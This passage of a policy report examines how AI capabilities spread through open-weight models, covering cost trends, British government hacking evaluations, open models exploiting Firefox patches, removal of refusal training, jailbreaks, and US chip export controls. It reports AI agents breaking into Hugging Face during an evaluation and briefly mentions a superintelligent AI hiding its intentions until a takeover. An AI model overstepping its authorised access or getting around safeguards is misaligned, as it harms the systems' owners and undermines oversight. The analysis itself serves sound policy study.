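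These figures probably overstate the usual rate. They exclude reasoning models, which generate many more tokens per answer, and the fastest declines all began after January 2024. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoided part of the problem by counting the cost of every token used to run a whole benchmark. It found that the cost of achieving a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI now also gives a very rough figure of 5- to 10-fold, and acknowledges that its earlier analysis was more vulnerable to models tuned for benchmarks. At those rates, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 to $2,000 two years later.

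The rate at which costs fall still varies widely by level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. A tenfold reduction would take about eight months at the faster rate and more than four years at the slower one. A government therefore cannot use the average rate to predict when a particular dangerous skill will become cheap.

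Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models to separate technical progress from price competition, since anyone can host these models and hosts cannot charge much above cost. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, which was about 1.3-fold a year, they attributed a roughly threefold annual reduction in cost to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts that estimate at 3.22-fold, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

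Some of this progress helps hosts but not owners of gaming cards. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives the example of a DeepSeek model whose mixture-of-experts design cuts the computation per token 18-fold. Even at 4 bits, its 671 billion parameters take up about 336 gigabytes, far more than a gaming card's memory.

Frontier models are getting more expensive to run, even as any given level of ability gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models grew and reasoned for longer. A person with a fixed budget gets a better model every year but may fall further behind those who can pay for the best.

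### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, proposed a simple model of how both can happen at once. It deals with the cost of training. A developer invests i dollars, hardware converts the money into a number of operations b, and algorithms convert the operations into performance p:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i).

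The combined function f_c is called compute efficiency. It rises as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so the same investment buys more performance each year.

Any fixed level of performance therefore gets cheaper to reach, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But a developer that keeps spending the same amount also gets a better model. This performance effect benefits all developers, including the largest investors, who reach new capabilities first. By the time a mid-sized company can afford to train a model with a given capability, the largest investors have moved on to something more advanced, and they have moved on again by the time individuals can afford it.

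As a rough illustration, suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls 4.5-fold a year, from a threefold gain in algorithms and a 1.5-fold gain in chips. A company with $10 million could train it in about three years, and a hobbyist with $1,000 in about nine. If the leading developer's budget stayed at $1 billion, it would still be outspending the company by 100 to one. But Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year, and after three years at that rate the leader would be outspending the company by about 4,300 to one if the company's budget stayed fixed.

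The assumed rate is close to an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level would fall about a thousandfold in five years. Developers that follow the leaders may cut costs faster by copying them. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* discusses annual cost reductions of 16- to 26-fold for some levels of benchmark performance, though one participant in the discussion thinks such figures overstate the underlying progress. If costs fell 16-fold a year, the company would need less than two years.

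Even so, the hobbyist would wait about five years at that rate, while in practice owners of gaming cards wait about one, because they download models instead of training them. Pilz and colleagues first assume that each actor can use only the models it has trained itself, then acknowledge that publication, hosted access and theft all break this assumption. The short lag on gaming cards therefore depends heavily on developers choosing to publish small models. If every capable developer stopped, the lag would lengthen, perhaps to years. But as training gets cheaper, more developers could publish such models, and a ban would have to reach all of them.

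The model has other weaknesses. It assumes that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms, although leading companies increasingly keep theirs secret. Its curves are conceptual, so it cannot predict how long a capability takes to spread. The leaders' advantage also shrinks on tasks with a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) makes a related argument about inference. It compares how well the best available model predicts text with how well a model that a user can run on a fixed budget does. Eventually the fixed budget is enough to run even the largest model, and the gap disappears. Pilz and colleagues would reply that a small remaining advantage can still decide the outcome where opponents compete directly, as in trading or litigation.

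Despite these weaknesses, the model is useful for planning. Dangerous capabilities will usually appear first at a few large developers. Governments can identify these developers and require them to test their AI models and report the results. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before smaller actors catch up the "critical period". During this period, defenders can use the more capable AI to find and repair software flaws, and governments can tighten controls on other things an attacker needs, such as synthetic DNA.

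As training gets cheaper, more actors would become able to break an international agreement to stop building more powerful models. Pilz and colleagues conclude that a long pause would probably need global coordination and strict oversight of computing power, and that even these might not be enough.

Small models can also fall below training-compute thresholds, as gpt-oss-120b does. A developer would have to train a 32-billion-parameter model on about 52 trillion tokens to reach the European Union's threshold. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) argued that small models would be easier to hide from regulators.

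### The comparison with encryption

Encryption is the usual precedent for software that governments tried and failed to control. The United States long classed strong encryption as a munition and required exporters to get a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let people encrypt their email on a home computer, and copies soon spread abroad. The government moved commercial encryption to a less strict civilian control list in 1996 and lifted most of the remaining limits in 2000. Cheap computers were only part of the reason, as American software companies also complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and a federal court had ruled that source code was a form of speech.

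The comparison with encryption works well for a model that fits on a gaming card. Copying the file costs almost nothing, no government can recall the copies, and suitable hardware gets cheaper every year. If a country forbids its own companies to publish such models, those companies may lose users to foreign competitors, as American encryption companies feared they would.

The comparison with PGP works less well for the largest models. Practically any computer could run PGP, but Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that far fewer people could obtain the hardware for a leading AI model than could download the model. The amount of hardware also matters more for AI, because a data centre can run vastly more AI agents than a phone but can't encrypt a message any more securely. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated in October 2026 that all the AI memory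 shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once, or billions based on efficient open models. A few states control most of that hardware, so controls on chips can still limit large-scale use after the weights are public, though less so as efficient models improve.

Making an unbreakable cipher stronger adds little, so export controls on encryption had nothing left to protect once good ciphers were available abroad. AI models are still improving, and a government that restricts the newest ones denies others something they cannot yet download, at least for some months.

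The comparison with encryption is weakest on who benefits. Encryption can hide criminals' messages, but it mainly protects people from theft and spying, so the export controls left ordinary users less secure. An AI model's hacking skills help attackers as well as defenders, and in biology the balance may be worse for defenders. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

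## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: what open models offer to attackers and defenders

Hacking is the dangerous skill that outside testers have measured most closely in open models. Much of the recent evidence concerns GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August 2026. The tests give governments a rough idea of how long open models take to match frontier models at hacking.

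### The British tests of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each of which may have been the strongest open model when it was released.

One part of the evaluation had 70 separate tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). Of these, 18 suit a technically minded person with little security background, 25 need one to three years of experience in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier,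 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

The other part tested whether a model could plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI averaged each model's progress over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. Kimi K3 later averaged 17 steps.

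| Open model | Closed model it matched on the 70 tasks | Lag | Result on the 32-step network | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | level with Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

AISI estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had given 6 to 10 months. V4-Pro does not quite fit the new range, because on the network it fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier in hacking even then.

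CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, also concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, but rated it well below the strongest closed American models.

The open models were much cheaper to run. At list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the separate tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could run V4-Pro on the network about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help if success varies by chance from one run to the next, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

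AISI acknowledges that its simulated networks had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a well-defended company would be harder to break into. It used only a few networks and treats the results as weaker evidence than those from the 70 tasks. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not sustain such a long job. However, AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did little to tune them, and a determined attacker would have more reason to make that effort.

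### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox exploits

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, whereas Moonshot removed material on finding such flaws from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls.

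GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, a test of turning real flaws into working attacks. Its higher CyberGym score than Fable 5's may again be partly because Anthropic redirected certain requests to a weaker model.

In October 2026, Barry placed GLM-5.3 first among open models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Its score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. This lag is near the top of AISI's range, but the two organisations used different tests, so the difference does not show that the lag has grown since July.

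Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Firefox's source code is public, so a security fix can appear there before users receive the update that contains it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits, or attacks that use a flaw, for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. Each exploit needed only one click by the victim. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the model worked autonomously, and more than 200 million people use Firefox.

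Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already found and fixed these flaws, so only users who had not yet received the update were exposed. Anthropic notes that this kind of work used to depend on scarce experts in reverse engineering. In Anthropic's tests, its closed model Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Epoch AI counted releases and Anthropic counted patches, so the two success rates are not comparable. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability, and by the autumn anyone could download a model with at least part of that ability.

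### What a similar lag would bring next

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results for two closed OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

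AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general goal.

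OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar hacking ability would appear between March and June 2027, and users could run it without safeguards. Such a model could come sooner, because the older GPT-6 Astra also solved the network.

This projection could easily be wrong. AISI warned in July that its measured lag did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. On 8 December it reported that an open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had largely done so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tests the two models on three new networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Mythos 5 was at the closed frontier in June, and the weights of K3.1 Pro came out about five months later. It reached this level despite Moonshot's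 filtering. However, neither model completed AISI's hardest network, so open models are still some way behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". A steady gap still means that open models are becoming more dangerous, because they improve as quickly as the closed ones they follow. Like METR, AISI measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7. The calculation used earlier for METR's figures gives a ratio between closed and open models of

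2^(4 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.8 for a four-month lag and 2^(7 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.8 for a seven-month lag.

The best closed models could therefore complete tasks about two to three times as long as the best open ones. At that rate, the tasks open models can complete would become almost six times as long in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then surpassed the February projection, so the true rate may be higher.

### Why safeguards do not survive publication

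The controls that a host places on a closed model do not carry over to downloaded copies of an open one, so the main safeguard left is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Refusal training works by changing the model's weights, and AISI says that people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily.

There is little to reverse in current open models. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but its refusals did not interfere with the tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the same test on it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes Russian-language forums where hackers discussed how easy it was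 to get around GLM-5.2's limits.

Users can get past the safeguards on closed models too. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that work for many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a company that hosts its own model can block a jailbreak for every user at once, which nobody can do for downloaded copies.

With its two-week delay, Z.ai tried to get some of the benefit of controlled access before giving it up. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks gives a few security partners a useful first look, but is short compared with a lag of four to seven months.

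Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the very permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Flash's 320 billion parameters take up 160 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so three H100s can hold the model with room to spare, whereas Hyperstack used 32 to run Kimi K3. A small criminal group could buy three H100s and run Flash without going through any host.

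The evidence on biological misuse is thinner. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and GLM-5.2 again refused none. In 2025, OpenAI said its closed models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Even if open models lagged by a year, they would have reached that point in 2026. But tests like SaferAI's mostly measure what a model can explain and whether it refuses. They do not establish that a novice could obtain the materials and do the laboratory work.

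### The adaptation buffer

If dangerous skills reach open models within months, governments can try to stop the spread or use the time to prepare for it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner argues for preparing. The essay responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

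Toner agrees that such attacks are a serious threat, but objects to the goal of preventing access indefinitely. A government can influence the most advanced AI at any given time by concentrating on a few developers with enormous computing clusters, but keeping a fixed ability from spreading, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, gets harder every year because of the access effect. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

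Toner therefore proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. The idea is close to Heim and Pilz's "critical period". For hacking, preparation could mean helping the operators of power grids and hospitals improve their security, building the best AI into widely used defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. Governments could lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases or by recognising dangerous abilities earlier. Toner thus supports some restrictions on access, provided that they allow time for other measures.

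Mozilla's experience shows how much a defender can fix during a buffer. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project also patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month.

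Yet Firefox was also the browser that GLM-5.3 exploited in Epoch AI's experiment. A fix protects users only once they install it, and until then, publishing it can help attackers. In *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn thinks frontier models can find and repair flaws in the time available, but that deploying the repairs is the hard part. Mozilla can send updates directly to its users, but a hospital may have to test an update on old equipment that it cannot easily switch off, and a buffer of four to seven months leaves it little time.

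Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult. Someone may also find a technique that suddenly makes existing open models much better at hacking, and defenders would then have no new release as a warning. These are serious weaknesses, but most apply to non-proliferation as well. Toner also observes that many people who call for non-proliferation actually want to delay open releases by a year or two, which is close to Toner's position.

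Toner is more hopeful about chip export controls as a way to limit how many organisations can train frontier models.

### Waiting for a first incident

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander makes a case for waiting longer before acting against open models. He argues that people resist even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster, then demand drastic action once one has happened. Campaigners should therefore spend their limited influence on dangers where acting after the first incident would be too late. Alexander includes a takeover by superintelligent AI among these, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready.

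Alexander does not think criminal hacking qualifies. Attacks may cause billions of dollars in damage, but governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. Bioterrorism is more frightening, but most people who attempt it fail, and the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia have a median death toll of zero. Alexander argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would alarm governments into banning open models before a catastrophic one became possible. Until then, people would remain free to own an AI model that no company can restrict or take away.

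Alexander names the main weakness of this argument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody may attempt a small attack before a catastrophic one becomes possible. If attempts happen at random, A years apart on average, and the dangerous improvement takes D years, the chance of getting no warning is

e^(−D ÷ A).

If the improvement takes one year and there is one attempt every five years, the chance of no warning is about 82%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent, but even with one a year the chance would be 37%. These inputs are only illustrations, but they show that attempts would have to become quite common before a government could rely on getting a warning.

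A ban after the first incident would also leave attackers with the models already published. A government could still act against the hosts of models that need a data centre, so the case for waiting is stronger for those models than for ones that run on a few chips.

A first incident may also be hard to recognise. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen this rise since September. The NCSC linked the attacks' low cost to automated hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models. One such hacking tool was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October.

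The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It responded by urging organisations to improve their basic security. A gradual rise in ordinary attacks, with open models as one cause among several, may never produce the moment of alarm that Alexander expects. Alexander could fairly reply that the response has been mild because the attacks have done limited damage.

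### Whether open models help defenders more

Supporters of open models argue that defenders need them as much as attackers do. Their best example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web.

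In such an emergency, a company can run an open model without sending sensitive data to an outside provider, and no provider can withdraw it halfway through. A closed model might also refuse a security team's requests, because they can look much like an attacker's. Axios reported that Graphistry, a security firm, called GLM-5.2 the first open model it would recommend to customers who want near-frontier performance in this work.

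Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue's claim is overstated and argues that developers should not publish dangerous capabilities. Ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment, can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, gives a more general reason to expect attackers to gain more in the near term. An exploit either works or fails, so an automated attacker gets a clear signal and can try again. A defender often has no such signal. Defensive changes also affect systems in use, and a bad one can cause the same disruption as an attack, so a person has to approve each important step. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat reports, and says that autonomous defences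 are not yet reliable enough to depend on.

Hugging Face is an AI company with the staff and equipment to deploy a large model at short notice, so its success is weak evidence of how a hospital would manage. The break-in also complicates the case for keeping models closed, since agents from a closed developer carried it out. Vetted access to a closed model can give defenders much of what an open one does, as it did for Mozilla, but only if the developer grants it quickly and to enough organisations.

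Some supporters of open models have begun to reconsider the risks. Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures nicknamed "Black October". Lambert describes a surge in known flaws that will take a long time to level off, but also sees the strain on security teams as a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs.

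Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more seems to depend on how quickly an organisation can repair its systems. A well-staffed software company can use AI to find flaws before attackers do, while an organisation that takes months to install updates gives attackers time to exploit flaws that others have already fixed. The NCSC finds that today's AI-driven attacks are easy to detect, which helps both kinds of organisation, but it warns that future tools may be stealthier.

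## The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 and the control of chips

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to use American control of AI chips to decide, country by country, who could train a frontier model. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, two days before companies had to comply. American policy has since loosened in some places and tightened in others. The newest rule, from November 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

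### How the rule would have worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, explained its reasoning in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Training a frontier model takes a large cluster of advanced chips, so a government that controls where companies build these clusters also controls where they can train the models. BIS feared that the models would strengthen hostile armies and help non-experts develop chemical or biological weapons. Any chip sent abroad might end up with a buyer the United States wanted to exclude, and Chinese companies had reportedly been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. But BIS also wanted other countries to benefit from AI, and American developers to be free to build data centres abroad. It therefore made the licence requirement worldwide but exempted the sales that worried it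 least.

| Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|
| 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | generally no licence, if the buyer certified how it would use the chips |
| Most other countries | up to 1,700 H100s for a single company without a licence; about 50,000 for the whole country from 2025 to 2027; up to 320,000 for a company that met strict security conditions |
| China and other countries under an American arms embargo | an effective ban, as before |

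The rule did not count H100s. It used a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives each middle-group country's allocation as 790 million TPP, and

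790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s.

A country could double its allocation by signing an agreement with the United States.

The rule also limited where cloud companies could build data centers. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that the largest American companies had to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that BIS did not leave this to the market because cloud companies build where power is cheap and governments offer incentives, and some of those places are hard to insulate from Beijing.

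BIS designed these limits around training and set the exemption for small orders well below what a frontier training run needs. But the exempted 1,700 H100s could hold 53 copies of Kimi K3, at 32 chips each. A company in the middle group could have run a near-frontier open model for thousands of customers without a licence.

### Closed and published weights

For the first time, BIS also required a licence to export model weights, but only for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS wanted developers to store these weights abroad only under strict security, because a thief could copy them and immediately send them anywhere. It placed no new restrictions on foreign customers' use of the models through apps and programming interfaces.

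Published weights needed no licence, however much computation was used to train them. The threshold for closed models would also have risen whenever someone published a larger model, according to National Law Review. If a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with less would no longer have needed a licence. Restricting those closed models would have achieved little, because anyone could have downloaded an equivalent one.

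However, training computation is a poor measure of whether two models are equally capable. Moonshot's K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 using an estimated one-seventeenth of the computation in BIS's threshold. An open model as efficient as K2.5 could have matched a controlled closed model without changing the threshold, and companies would still have had to apply for licences to export a closed model no better than one available for free.

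### Objections and withdrawal

The list of favoured allies included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members. A company in Germany could buy chips almost freely, while one in Poland faced a national cap. Rhodium Group objected that this split the EU's single market. It also thought that fixed caps on chips and fixed shares of capacity sometimes went against market logic and would become outdated as AI changed. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* argued that the chip restrictions would hurt the United States, which they were supposed to help.

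A week after BIS issued the rule, DeepSeek released R1 and charged about 4% of what OpenAI charged for o1, a comparable reasoning model. Some observers concluded that efficient models had made large clusters unnecessary. Rhodium Group disagreed, because frontier developers could adopt the same efficiencies and spend the savings on larger models. But it thought R1 had made advanced AI much easier to spread, because DeepSeek had published the weights and details of the training.

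Another objection was that countries facing caps would turn to Chinese suppliers. BIS's approach depended on tying these countries to American technology before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. Rhodium Group doubted there was much time to do this. It cited a report that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had raised the share of usable chips on its line for Huawei's AI processors from 20% to 40% in a year. Dutch and Japanese engineers were also still servicing the machines in Chinese factories.

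As of November 2026, China still could not make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for export, so the predicted switch to Chinese suppliers would have been slow. Nobody can say how hard capped countries would have tried to switch, because BIS never enforced the caps. Enforcement would also have been difficult. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* warned that tightening the rules was easier than enforcing them.

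BIS announced the withdrawal on 13 May 2025. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive", as Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries. On the same day it issued guidance on the penalties for letting American chips train or run Chinese models, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025).

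BIS promised a replacement but took a long time to produce one. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change* describes a 2026 proposal that would simplify the process for orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and set much stricter terms for larger orders. After reports that the old rule was coming back, the Commerce Department called that rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

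### The H20 and the trouble with processing speed

The controls on China itself had been in force since October 2022, and they too relied on TPP. Under the October 2023 version, a data-centre chip needed a licence for China if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within these limits, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9.

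| Chip | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 80 | 3,300 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 96 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 141 | 4,800 |

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing speed, which makes it a poor chip for training. But memory bandwidth matters more for a single user running a trained model, and the H20 has about a fifth more bandwidth than the H100. Its maximum speed on gpt-oss-120b is about 800 tokens a second, compared with 670 for the H100. The H20 also has more memory, so a host needs fewer H20s than H100s to hold a large model.

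The H100 regains its advantage over the H20 when many people use a model at once. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic, about 75 users can share each reading of the weights on an H100 before arithmetic becomes the limit, compared with about nine on an H20. Processing a long prompt also takes a lot of arithmetic. No single figure can therefore measure a chip's value for inference, which depends on the model, the length of the prompts and the number of users. A TPP limit low enough to catch every chip that runs models well would also catch many ordinary chips, while leaving the limit unchanged allows manufacturers to reduce a chip's arithmetic performance and keep its memory.

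In December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, which it described as critical to both training and inference at scale. The restriction covered only memory sold separately, so Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which has the memory built in. In April 2025 the Trump administration closed that gap by requiring a licence for the H20 and for chips with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth. But that summer it agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue.

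The H200 was a larger concession, since it matches the H100's processing speed and has far more memory. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse any application to sell the chip to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200 and its equivalents, with limits on TPP and memory bandwidth. The seller must show that American buyers have enough supply, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of the volume sold for use in the United States. This limit rises with American sales, so it restrains China's share of the supply more than the number of chips it gets.

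### Smuggling and renting

Chinese companies have also obtained chips that BIS never licensed. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Prosecutors have pursued only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced one of its larger cases, against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, that is about 4,700 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate.

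A Chinese company can avoid the risks of smuggling by renting chips that stay in another country. American export law did not forbid this until November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, a view BIS confirmed in 2014. The AI Diffusion Rule would have partly closed the gap by requiring buyers in allied countries to promise not to rent outsiders enough capacity to train a frontier model.

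Renting chips became a scandal in late 2026. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, also covering the affair, refers to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. That would have bought about 200,000 H100s at the launch price, though newer chips cost more. House Democrats have asked for records to find out whether officials mishandled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

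### The rule of November 2026

BIS responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal, which involves Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

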